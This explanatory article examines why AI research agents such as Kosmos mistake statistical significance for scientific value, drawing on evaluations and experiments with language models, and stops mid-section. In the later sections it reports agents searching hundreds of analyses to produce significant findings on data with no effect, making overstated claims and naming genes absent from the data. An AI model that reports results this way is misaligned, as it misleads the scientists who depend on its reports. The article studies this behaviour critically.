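# How AI research agents mistake statistical significance for scientific value, and how to prevent it

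## What a significance test measures and what it leaves out

AI research agents are software systems that use a language model to plan and run data analyses, search the scientific literature and write up findings with little human input. Many of those findings rest on significance tests, statistical methods from the 1920s and 1930s that researchers use to judge whether a pattern in data is more than chance variation. Results that pass such a test are called "statistically significant". The term is misleading because "significant" means important in everyday English, and a statistically significant result can be too small to matter or can repeat what a field has known for decades. An agent that presents such a result as a discovery mistakes statistical significance for scientific value, meaning what a finding is worth to its field, as people did long before these agents existed.

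### What an agent does in a run

A run is one complete execution of an agent on one objective and one dataset. A scientist supplies both, such as a request to find out what differs between healthy and diseased cells and why, with a table of protein measurements from each. The agent splits the objective into tasks. In an analysis task, it writes code, runs it on the data and records the output, often a table of estimates and p-values. In a literature task, it searches for papers and extracts relevant findings. The results of both kinds of task go into a shared memory, a running summary that the agent uses to plan the next round of tasks. After the last round, it writes a report from the memory. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which averages 166 analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks per run.

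An AI research agent has to select a few findings from hundreds of outputs. It is tempting to sort them by p-value, since almost every analysis produces one, always on the same scale from 0 to 1.

### The basic terms

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that an effect is exactly zero (for example, that there is no difference between two groups or no association between two quantities). The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if there were no effect. The p-value is not the probability that there is no effect, because its calculation assumes there is none.

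The "other assumptions" matter more than a reader would guess from most textbook definitions. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists among them random sampling or random assignment, and also that nobody chose to present this particular analysis because of its p-value. A small p-value is a sign that something in the whole set of assumptions may be wrong, but it can't be used to identify which one.

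Effect size is how large a difference or association is. Researchers express it in the units of the measurement (months of survival, milligrams per litre) or in standard deviations, which measure how widely individuals spread around their average. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so a difference of half a standard deviation between the average heights of two groups of men would be about 3.5 centimetres.

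A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimated effect size is. It is the range of effect sizes that a significance test would not reject at a stated level. To build a 95% interval, an analyst can in principle test every possible effect size, not only zero, and keep those with a p-value above 0.05. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals made this way over many studies will contain the true value. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that one particular interval contains the true value.

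Power is the probability, before a study begins, that its test will be significant if an effect of a given size is real. It rises with the size of the effect and the number of people or samples in the study. Researchers often aim for 80%.

The last term is multiplicity, the rise in false positives when someone runs many tests and reports the best results. A single test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, and twenty independent tests of this kind have a 64% chance of producing at least one. If each of 166 analysis tasks included one test and there were no real effects to find, the run would still yield about eight significant results on average.

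### Why significance depends on sample size

Take two groups with n people in each, and let d be the difference between their averages in standard deviations. Chance alone makes that difference wobble from one study to the next, and the typical size of the wobble, the standard error, is √(2/n) standard deviations. A test compares the observed difference with its standard error. The ratio is the test statistic z:

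z ≈ d × √(n/2)

A z beyond about 1.96 in either direction gives a p-value below 0.05, and the p-value shrinks as z moves further from zero. The value of z depends on the effect size and the sample size, and either can make it large. Quadrupling the number of people doubles z even when the effect stays the same.

Two imaginary studies show where this leads.

| | Large study | Small study |
|---|---|---|
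| People per group | 50,000 | 40 |
| Difference, in standard deviations | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| z | 3.16 | 1.79 |
| p-value | 0.0016 | 0.07 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.008 to 0.032 | −0.04 to 0.84 |
| Power, if the true difference is the one observed | 89% | 43% |

If the measurement were men's height, the large study would have found a gap of 1.4 millimetres and the small study one of 2.8 centimetres. An agent that ranks its findings by p-value puts the 1.4-millimetre gap first. If it also drops findings with p-values above 0.05, it leaves the 2.8-centimetre gap out of the report.

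The small study is still not a discovery. Its interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.84, so the true difference could be zero or large, and the sensible response is to collect more data. With 80 people per group, the same difference would give a p-value of about 0.01. The large study doesn't need more data because its interval already shows that the effect is tiny, which is useful information that the p-value of 0.0016 does not convey.

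A real experiment fits the formula closely. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in selected users' feeds and measured the words those users then wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, report that when users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with about 155,000 people per group. The formula gives a test statistic of 5.57, and the paper reports 5.63, ignoring the sign. That is very strong evidence that the effect is not exactly zero, but it doesn't show that a change of one word in a thousand matters. It might matter on a platform with a vast number of users, but that requires a separate argument.

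*Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2017) argues that an effect of exactly zero is hardly ever plausible in the biomedical and social sciences. Effects in these fields are small and vary between people, and measurements have systematic errors. If the true difference is never quite zero, a large enough study will always find significance, and the p-value mostly reflects the sample size. This is a problem in information systems research, where studies frequently have well over 10,000 observations. *Too Big to Fail* (Lin, Lucas and Shmueli, 2013) surveyed such studies and found many papers that supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient.

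In small samples, significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. In a study with 40 people per group, a difference has to reach 0.44 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.40, every significant positive result from a study of that size overstates it. McShane and colleagues note that noisy estimates that pass a significance filter are biased upwards and often have the wrong sign. So an agent that keeps only significant results will collect exaggerated effects from small datasets and trivial ones from large datasets.

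### Four questions that the p-value does not settle

The value of a finding depends on how large the effect is, how believable the claim is, how new it is, and what follows if it is true.

These questions regroup the factors that McShane and colleagues say researchers should weigh alongside the p-value: prior evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, study design and data quality, real-world costs and benefits, and novelty. They call these the "currently subordinate factors" because journals usually consider them only after a result has passed the 0.05 threshold, and then often briefly.

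The p-value helps answer only part of one of the four questions, whether the result is real. A very small p-value makes chance a poor explanation for a result, which is some reason to believe it, but it doesn't rule out a biased sample, a faulty instrument or a hidden third factor. Judging the size of an effect requires an estimate and an interval. Judging novelty requires checking the literature. The finding that smokers get more lung cancer is large, solid and consequential, but an agent that rediscovered it in hospital records would have added nothing. The consequences of a result depend on how someone could use it. A drug that slightly lowers the risk of death may be well worth having if it is cheap, safe and suitable for millions of people, whereas a far larger effect on a laboratory measurement may not change what anyone does.

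McShane and colleagues would publish a result with a p-value of 0.2 if it bore on a question of interest and was interpreted accurately, and they would not take a p-value of 0.001 as proof of anyone's favourite theory. They also refuse to turn their factors into a template, because they expect researchers would apply it as mechanically as they now apply the 0.05 threshold. Their warning is relevant to anyone building an agent, since software is good at executing checklists. An agent needs to answer the four questions with arguments rather than scores from one to five.

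### Three errors that people run together

Critics of significance testing often attack several faults at once. Three matter here, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The large study above illustrates the error of mistaking significance for importance. Its effect is real and the calculation is right, but the finding has almost no value. This mistake is common among trained people. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how more than 15,000 researchers, students and professionals read statistical results. In one survey, 35% of 418 Spanish academic psychologists agreed that a significant result implies an important effect. In another, about a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students believed that statistical significance guarantees clinical significance. In a third, 30% of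 psychologists who could name an effect-size statistic made the mistake, compared with 54% of those who could not. The surveys differ too much in wording and population to give a single overall rate.

Dichotomous reading is the habit of treating results on either side of a threshold as different in kind, so that a p-value of 0.049 means "there is an effect" and 0.051 means "there is none". The literature also calls this "dichotomania", as in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025). In an example from Greenland and colleagues, two trials of a treatment both find a difference of exactly 3 units, but their standard errors are 1 and 2, giving p-values of 0.003 and 0.13. A dichotomous reader concludes that the trials conflict, even though their estimates are identical. If an effect is real and two studies each have 80% power to detect it, there is a 32% chance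 of such an apparent conflict, with one result significant and the other not.

Then there are false positives, where the reported effect does not exist. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which only 100 are correct, with 80% power and a threshold of 0.05. They will get 80 true positives and, from the 900 others, 45 false ones, so 36% of their significant results are wrong. In general, if φ is the share of null hypotheses that are true, α the threshold and 1−β the power, the false share is

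αφ / (αφ + (1−β)(1−φ))

In *Statistical Significance Revisited*, Machete (2026) objects that nobody can know φ in practice and that the formula treats power as the same for every real effect. Both objections are sound, and they are reasons not to quote 36% as a fact about any actual field. Even so, the 5% threshold is not the share of significant results that are false.

An agent that ranks its findings by exact p-value instead of using a threshold no longer divides them into significant and non-significant, but it still puts the difference of 0.02 at the top. Correcting for multiple testing, which requires smaller p-values as the number of tests grows, makes false positives rarer, but real but trivial effects from huge samples survive the correction most easily.

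### An old warning

The distinction between statistical and scientific significance predates most significance tests. In *Mathematical vs. Scientific Significance*, Boring (1919) described psychologists who compare men and women on a mental test, compute that the men will do better 99 times out of 100, and remain convinced that there is no true difference. Boring sided with the psychologists, writing that "statistical ability, divorced from a scientific intimacy with the fundamental observations, leads nowhere."

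Boring argued that the formulas describe the samples, while scientists want to know about the wider groups behind them, and that samples of people seldom represent those groups faithfully. Later writers, including McShane, Gal and Duhachek, cite his paper on the confusion of significance with practical importance, but he was questioning whether a result can be believed, not how large the effect is. His complaint has become more pressing as datasets have grown, because more data shrink the random error in an estimate but leave any bias in the selection of people unchanged. With 50,000 people per group, a bias of 0.02 standard deviations is enough to produce the p-value of 0.0016 with no real effect.

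The modern procedure developed over the following two decades from two incompatible theories. Lytsy and colleagues recount that Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of the evidence against a null hypothesis in a particular case, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for choosing between two hypotheses that would limit the rate of errors in the long run. Textbooks merged the two theories, and researchers came to treat a p-value below 0.05 as both evidence against the null hypothesis and a decision to reject it. Machete notes that Fisher cautioned against prescribing any specific threshold.

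By 2016 the misuse was bad enough for the American Statistical Association to issue a formal statement, which it had never before done on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, present its six principles, which in paraphrase run:

1. P-values can indicate how poorly the data fit a specified statistical model.
2. They do not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.
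3. Nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.
4. Proper inference requires full reporting, including how many hypotheses the researchers explored and how they chose what to present.
5. A p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result.
6. A p-value alone is not a good measure of the evidence about a hypothesis.

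The fifth principle addresses the confusion of significance with importance. Its explanation covers both imaginary studies above. Any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurement precise enough, and a large effect can produce an unimpressive p-value if the sample is small. Wasserstein and Lazar admit that nothing in the statement was new, and that statisticians had been giving the same warnings for decades "to little avail".

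Statisticians still disagree about what should replace current practice. McShane and colleagues want to drop significance thresholds altogether. Machete defends the tests, whose purpose is to control error rates, and sees the call to retire significance as an attack on the foundations of both Fisher's theory and Neyman and Pearson's. Daniel Benjamin and 71 coauthors take a middle position, proposing to lower the threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. Machete grants that this would reduce false positives but also cause tests to miss more real effects. The stricter threshold would not help an agent sort the two imaginary studies. The large study's p-value of 0.0016 would still pass, while the small study's power to detect a difference of 0.40 would drop from 43% to 15%.

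## The evidence that agents make this mistake

Edison Scientific released the research agent Kosmos in November 2025 with an evaluation of its reports. Mitchener and colleagues, who developed Kosmos, found that its interpretations were right much less often than its calculations. They thought the likely cause was its "propensity to conflate statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones". Developers have little reason to invent a fault in their own product, so their explanation deserves some weight, but the evaluation did not test it directly.

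### How experts rated Kosmos

Kosmos's developers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and sorted them into results Kosmos computed from the dataset (data analysis), findings from published papers (literature), and claims about what the results mean (interpretation). Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted, without access to the code or papers behind it. Depending on the type of statement, they reran analyses, searched the literature, or judged whether an inference was reasonable. If an expert answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the developers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

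| Type of statement | Supported | Likely count | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71% to 86% |

Mitchener and colleagues give the percentages. The counts are reconstructed, but they are the only whole numbers that fit all the percentages and add up to 102. The intervals are calculated from the counts.

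An average Kosmos report makes 75 to 100 claims, so at the overall accuracy rate about 15 to 20 of them would be wrong. The accuracy rate for interpretations is much less certain because it rests on only 19 statements, and it could be close to one in three or better than three in four. The gap between analysis and interpretation is 28 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 5 to 50. Kosmos is probably worse at interpretation, but the data don't show by how much. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the statements were independent, when all of them come from three reports.

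### What the raters were asked

Evaluators were instructed to judge whether each interpretation statement was a "logically reasonable inference" from the report and its context. They were not instructed to judge whether the finding was large, new or useful, so a sound conclusion that Kosmos drew from a trivial result would have counted as supported.

Raters were also told to assume that the context was correct and not to run their own analyses, so an interpretation could pass even if the numbers it was based on were wrong. The share of interpretations that were true may therefore be lower than 57.9%.

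Data-analysis ratings had a different weakness, because a statement could pass and still mislead readers. In one statement that passed, the correlation between two molecules, betaine and carnosine, "lost significance" after Kosmos controlled for a third, D-xylitol, dropping from 0.910 to 0.744 (p = 0.149). The rater reproduced these numbers exactly. But the p-value is consistent with a group of only six mice, and with so few, the 95% interval around 0.744 runs from about −0.4 to 0.98, which is too wide to show whether the correlation fell at all. The statement is accurate, but a reader could easily take "lost significance" to mean that D-xylitol explains the correlation, which would be a dichotomous reading.

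If the reconstruction is right, raters refuted eight interpretations. Mitchener and colleagues publish one of them, a claim about a small shift in membrane lipids. The rater refuted it partly because they could not tell whether the shift was large enough to matter. This example fits the explanation that Mitchener and colleagues call "likely", but they do not report how many of the other refuted interpretations had the same fault.

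### Errors in individual runs

In one run described in the paper, Kosmos analysed the wiring of neurons in eight datasets from five species. When it rescaled the measurements, the curves for the different species fell on top of each other, which suggested a shared pattern. Kosmos then compared each pair of datasets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from exactly the same distribution, and concluded that they were not alike. Mitchener and colleagues call this conclusion erroneous without giving a reason. With enough neurons, the test will detect differences too small to see on a graph, so Kosmos probably treated a trivial difference as an important one. It still went on to reproduce the main findings of the human study.

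In a run on type 2 diabetes, Kosmos used a weak result to help explain how a genetic variant lowers the risk of the disease. It used several databases to test whether five nearby genes were unusually common among the known targets of 12 proteins that regulate genes. One result, for a protein called ATF3, passed the 0.05 threshold, with a p-value of 0.042 based on two of the five genes. Another database match for ATF3 had a p-value of 0.31. Kosmos's synthesis still gave ATF3 a central place in a "plausible protective pathway". Independent data link one of the genes, SSR1, to diabetes, but a single p-value of 0.042 among so many tests adds very little evidence for ATF3.

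Other errors had little to do with significance. In a study of heart scarring, Kosmos and a human analyst each found 32 proteins that passed a strict threshold, 31 of them the same. Their estimates of effect size were almost identical. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant acts by disrupting a particular binding site, but current databases predict no such site at that position. In a study of how cooling protects the brains of mice, Kosmos ruled out one explanation because it found no strong correlations. The groups had only five or six mice each, so the lack of a strong correlation was weak evidence. Mitchener and colleagues also point out that the data recorded only the levels of molecules, not the rates at which they were made.

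Confusing statistical significance with scientific value therefore explains some of Kosmos's errors, but an agent that stopped making this mistake would still get mechanisms wrong and draw firm conclusions from data that can't support them.

### Irrelevant findings and valuable ones

Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims, as independent evaluators noted, and that it invents unusual metrics that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret. In the diabetes run, for example, it invented a "Mechanistic Ranking Score" to rank genetic variants. The score multiplied the probability that a variant was causal by one plus a tally of points for supporting evidence. A score of 6 has no obvious meaning to a biologist, although the ranking did agree with some experimental data.

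Sam Rodriques and Michaela Hinks (2025) warned customers more bluntly in the company's launch announcement that Kosmos often "chases statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings". They wrote that the company often runs it several times on the same objective to sample different lines of research, and that longer runs are more likely to pursue spurious correlations. These statements are based on the developers' experience, not a measurement, but one of the published case studies is consistent with them. In a run on Alzheimer's disease, the team generated reports after 8 and 35 rounds, preferred the discoveries from round 8, and rewrote their titles and summaries by hand before producing a final version.

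The experts' counts of valuable findings are evidence against this. Academic groups that worked with Edison reviewed Kosmos's output after 5, 10 and 20 rounds and listed the findings they considered "valuable or significant". The count rose roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The groups rated the valuable findings from round 20 as moderately to completely novel, with moderate to high depth of reasoning.

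Both observations can be true, since a longer run can produce more valuable findings and more worthless ones. The counts don't include the share of Kosmos's findings that experts consider valuable, which is needed to judge whether it is good at separating the two. The novelty ratings don't help either, because the groups rated only findings they had already picked out as valuable. The reviewers knew their subjects well, but many were not neutral because they were collaborators who had supplied the data.

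An agent that produces three good ideas and twenty poor ones may still be worth using if an expert can find the good ones quickly. But Mitchener and colleagues write that sorting good ideas from poor ones takes a lot of time and expertise, and that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant.

### Kosmos since the evaluation

The experts rated a system that is no longer current. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls it "Legacy Kosmos" and describes its replacement, an agent that works by writing code and discusses the approach with the scientist as it goes. This could help with interpretation, because the scientist can stop the agent from pursuing an irrelevant result. The old system ran from a single prompt, with no opportunity to intervene. It was also poor at judging how much analysis a question needed. When someone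 asked whether they could take two Claritin tablets (an allergy medicine) in one day, it built a complex model of how the body processes the drug.

White and colleagues write that Kosmos now "feels like a competent colleague" and that work with several universities has validated its ability to propose and test hypotheses at an expert level. They give no new figure for the accuracy of its interpretations. An outside audit in radiation biology doesn't provide one either, because it looked at individual hypotheses.

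Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* lists newer tests of how well AI agents complete set tasks. BixBench3 covers computational biology tasks on the scale of a research study and had results for 20 models by October 2026. LABBench2 covers a broader set of scientific research tasks. A repeat of the 2025 evaluation would instead need experts to rate statements from finished reports, ideally several hundred interpretations from dozens of runs, with a separate question about whether each finding matters.

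### Two sides of a threshold

Controlled experiments on language models give more precise evidence, though about a narrower error. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane and colleagues tested whether the models read p-values dichotomously, as either significant or not. They reused questions that McShane and Gal had put to human researchers in studies published in 2016 and 2017. Those researchers, from fields including medicine, psychology and economics, were much more likely to answer correctly when the p-value was below 0.05, even when the question was only about which of two averages was larger. Statisticians made the same mistake, though somewhat less.

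The experiments used three questions:

- **Description.** Terminal cancer patients who wrote about their blessings lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis, and those who wrote about other people's misfortunes lived 7.5 months. Which summary of the results is most accurate?
- **Prediction.** In a trial, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. Is a new patient from the same population more likely to recover on Drug A, less likely, or equally likely, or can this not be determined?
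- **Decision.** Given the same trial, which drug would you advise physicians to prescribe, or would you advise that there is no difference?

McShane and colleagues counted option A as correct every time: the first group lived longer, a new patient is more likely to recover on Drug A, and physicians should prescribe Drug A. They kept the results fixed and changed only the p-value, using ten values that included 0.049 and 0.051 as well as 0.099 and 0.101. In the drug trial, the tiny change from 0.049 to 0.051 would correspond to having about 295 patients per group instead of 300.

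They tested 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in August and September 2024, with 100 trials for each combination of question and p-value. They later added o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model chose option A at p-values of 0.049, 0.051 and 0.101, in that order.

| Model | Description | Prediction | Decision |
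|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100, 94, 79 | 100, 31, 0 | 100, 99, 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 99, 0 | 100, 100, 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100, 100, 90 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100 |
| GPT-4 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 1, 0 | 100, 100, 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98, 97, 12 | 100, 4, 0 | 100, 63, 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100, 100, 8 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 7, 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
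| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 100, 100, 99 | 75, 23, 7 | 71, 25, 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 99, 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100, 2, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 80, 0, 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100, 100, 0 | 100, 93, 0 | 100, 1, 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| o3-mini | 100, 94, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 18, 0 |

Answers changed most sharply around the 0.05 threshold on the prediction question. Seven of the original 12 models chose Drug A every time when the p-value was 0.049 and at most four times when it was 0.051. When McShane and colleagues asked models to explain their answers, the explanations tended to rely on the threshold. GPT-4o wrote in one trial that 0.049 was significant at the 5% level and in another that 0.051 was not enough to reject the null hypothesis. Its explanations mentioned significance even when the question contained no p-value.

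Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) reports McShane's view that every model tested showed a systematic inability to interpret basic results, but the table is more mixed. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the test, chose option A, the correct answer, every time, and GPT-4 did so on two of the three questions. These scores may overstate their ability, because the correct answer was always listed first, and a model that tends to pick the first option would do well without weighing the evidence.

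### Are the "correct" answers correct?

The description figures in the table come from a version of the question that could be read as being about patients in general. Another version began each option with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", which left only one correct answer, because 8.2 is more than 7.5 whatever the p-value. Most models did well on this version, but Claude 3 Opus chose the correct answer only 41 times out of 100 at a p-value of 0.051, and o3-mini only 15 times out of 100 at 0.101.

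The prediction question is more debatable. McShane and colleagues argue that, if nothing is known about the drugs beforehand, the probability that Drug A is better is

1 − p/2

where p is the two-sided p-value. This gives 97.55% at 0.049, 97.45% at 0.051 and about 95% at 0.101, so Drug A is always the better bet. The formula depends on a Bayesian assumption that treats all effect sizes as equally plausible before the trial. Someone who thinks that most new drugs do nothing would give a lower probability and might reasonably answer that it cannot be determined. But that person should be almost equally doubtful at 0.049, so the objection does not excuse a switch from 100 to 0.

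Under Neyman and Pearson's approach, a decision rule is supposed to produce such a switch. Researchers who commit in advance to a 5% error rate have to draw the line somewhere, and 0.051 falls on the wrong side of it. That defence of thresholds is fair in general, but it does not apply here because the question asked which drug was more likely to work, without setting an error rate or asking whether to reject a hypothesis.

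In the decision question, the models had to choose between Drug A, Drug B and advising that there was no difference. Without information about cost or side effects, Drug A is the sensible choice, since more patients recovered on it. The trial doesn't support the claim that there is no difference, but a cautious model had no better option because "cannot be determined" was not on the list. The drop between p = 0.049 and p = 0.051 is therefore better evidence of dichotomous reading than the overall number of "correct" answers.

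### Warnings in the prompt

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to do this. McShane and colleagues repeated every question with the American Statistical Association's six principles from 2016 added to the prompt, and again with only the third, the warning against relying on a threshold alone. They expected the warnings to help, but on the prediction question most of the models that had done best without them got worse. At a p-value of 0.051:

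| Model | No warning | Six principles | Third principle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 10 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 93 | 43 | 90 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 0 | 17 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 1 | 37 |

Claude 3 Haiku still chose Drug A every time when the p-value was 0.049, so the six principles introduced a sharp break at 0.05. McShane and colleagues suggest that mentioning p-values and significance may have led the models to give them more weight.

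By contrast, when the prompt included the third principle, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "cannot be determined" at all five tabulated p-values, even 0.01. This is a complete failure by the paper's scoring, but it is a different fault from dichotomous reading. The warning had made the model uniformly cautious, so its answer no longer depended on the threshold.

The results for o3-mini were more encouraging. In the version of the description question with an indisputable answer, its score at 0.101 rose from 15 to 61 with the six principles and to 72 with the third alone. Its answers to the decision question barely changed. The improvement on the description question is weak evidence that reasoning models make better use of a warning, because o3-mini was the only one in the study, but it does show that warnings did not always fail.

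### What newer models have shown

All 13 models are now outdated. In early 2025, McShane and colleagues doubted that making language models larger, or training them on more data and human feedback, would improve their reading of statistics. Their results can't show whether later models have improved. The test also differed greatly from the work of research agents, because the models had to answer with only the letter of an option, while an agent can calculate an interval, look up earlier trials and write a paragraph of explanation.

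*When Stability Fails* (2026), a more recent study, tested a task closer to an agent's daily work. It gave several language models a fixed table of gene-expression results and asked them to pick out the important genes. Like the output of standard software, the table listed an effect size and a measure of significance for each gene. The study varied the threshold and the wording of the request, and compared the models' choices with those of a conventional statistical procedure.

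The models often gave nearly the same answer each time they were given the same prompt, but their answers agreed poorly with the statistical reference. Small changes in wording altered which genes they selected. When the prompt relaxed the threshold, they selected more genes than the statistical procedure did, and they sometimes named genes that were not in the table. Running an agent several times and keeping the findings that recur does not ensure that those findings are correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

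An agent that filters the table with code can avoid many of these errors, because a program applies a threshold exactly and doesn't invent genes. But *When Stability Fails* used a statistical procedure as its reference, so an agent could match the reference perfectly without identifying which of the selected genes deserve a biologist's attention.

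## Why agents do it

Experiments so far have shown more about what agents do with p-values than why they do it. At least five causes are plausible, and several could act in the same run. The best supported is that agents use p-values to choose among many results, and the least supported is that they don't know how large an effect must be to matter.

### Habits learned from papers

Language models learn to write about research partly from research papers. Many papers treat a statistically significant result as an important one, and journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. A model trained on these papers probably picks up the same habits.

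The wording of a paper can sway a language model's judgment of the results. Medical abstracts sometimes contain "spin", wording that makes a treatment sound better than the results justify. In one sample of trials whose main result was not significant, about 60% of the abstracts contained it. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on 30 such abstracts from cancer trials and on versions that earlier researchers had rewritten without spin. The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised human experts' ratings by 0.71 points on average, and it raised every model's ratings by more.

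Many of these models could recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted 97% of the abstracts correctly and the average model sorted 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. But even the models that scored above 80% were swayed by spin more than the experts were.

This is only indirect evidence about significance. Spin makes a non-significant result look good, so a model that falls for it is judging the result by the abstract's wording and giving too little weight to the numbers, not overrating significance. The paired abstracts also differed in content, so some of the gap in ratings may reflect different facts. In one pair, the rewritten version added death rates and left out a comparison of clinical benefit.

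*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It checked whether each summary turned a finding about the participants into a claim about people in general, moved it from the past tense to the present, or made it a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

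The result for Claude fits poorly with the idea that published papers are to blame. The companies presumably trained their models on much the same scientific literature, so a habit that came from the literature alone should appear in all of them. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, may contribute because the raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers. Neither study varied the training. A direct test would train one copy of a model on ordinary papers and another on papers that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results. If both copies confused significance with importance equally often, the literature would not be the cause.

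### The p-value as a guide to what to pursue

An agent that hasn't been told what counts as interesting can judge findings by their p-values. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent computed all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons, then led with the "strongest statistically significant finding", which was that people with more education had fewer leisure activities per month (correlation −0.23, p = 0.019).

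A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation, and it could easily be due to chance. A dataset with ten unrelated variables would have 45 pairs, and the probability that at least one pair would have a p-value of 0.019 or lower is roughly 58%.

Agents also selected results this way in a larger experiment. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, measured after 6 and 12 months. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. A single test chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the trials it analysed, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in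 54%.

An agent that tested all 18 measurements once and reported the smallest p-value would find a significant result in at most about 60% of trials if the outcomes were independent. To reach 98%, it would need the best of about 76 independent tests. The agents could run that many because they could also choose subgroups and control variables. When Sol, Sonnet and Opus led with a significant result, they usually corrected for multiple testing, and the median number of tests they counted was between 312 and 378. With that many tests, an agent can almost always find a significant result. If Opus searched as widely in the other trials, it must often have declined to lead with one.

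To check whether the results drove Luna's choice of analysis, Gunsilius and colleagues reran it on random subsamples of each dataset. Luna chose its original analysis again in about 10% of the subsamples where that analysis looked at least as significant as before, and in only 0.3% of the others. In a separate exercise, they gave Luna real data on fast-food restaurants from a famous minimum-wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. Luna could measure employment in four ways, and it picked each measure at least twice as often when that measure gave the lowest p-value as when another did. It also favored one measure by default, choosing it 39% of the time even when another was more significant.

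Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the restaurant data. Its choice of analysis did not depend on the p-value, and in one run it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". But the same model reported significant results in 74% of the trials with no effects, so its restraint depended on the task.

These experiments are strong evidence that agents select on results, but they have two limitations. First, the researchers asked for a compelling finding, so an agent that searches for one is partly following instructions. Second, the experiments can't easily distinguish selecting by effect size from selecting by significance. Because z ≈ d × √(n/2), when every test uses about the same number of people, the smallest p-value belongs to the largest effect in standard deviations (d), and both ways of selecting mostly lead to the same choices. In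 a run on attitudes to immigration, Luna said it chose one outcome because it had "the clearest negative estimate", which could mean either. Researchers could tell the two apart by using datasets of very different sizes. An agent that passed over a large effect in a small dataset to pursue a tiny one in a huge dataset would be using the p-value.

### What summaries leave out

In a system like Kosmos, the part that plans the next round reads summaries of earlier work instead of the full output. If a summary describes a result as "significant" but omits the effect size, the planner can't distinguish a large effect from a trivial one.

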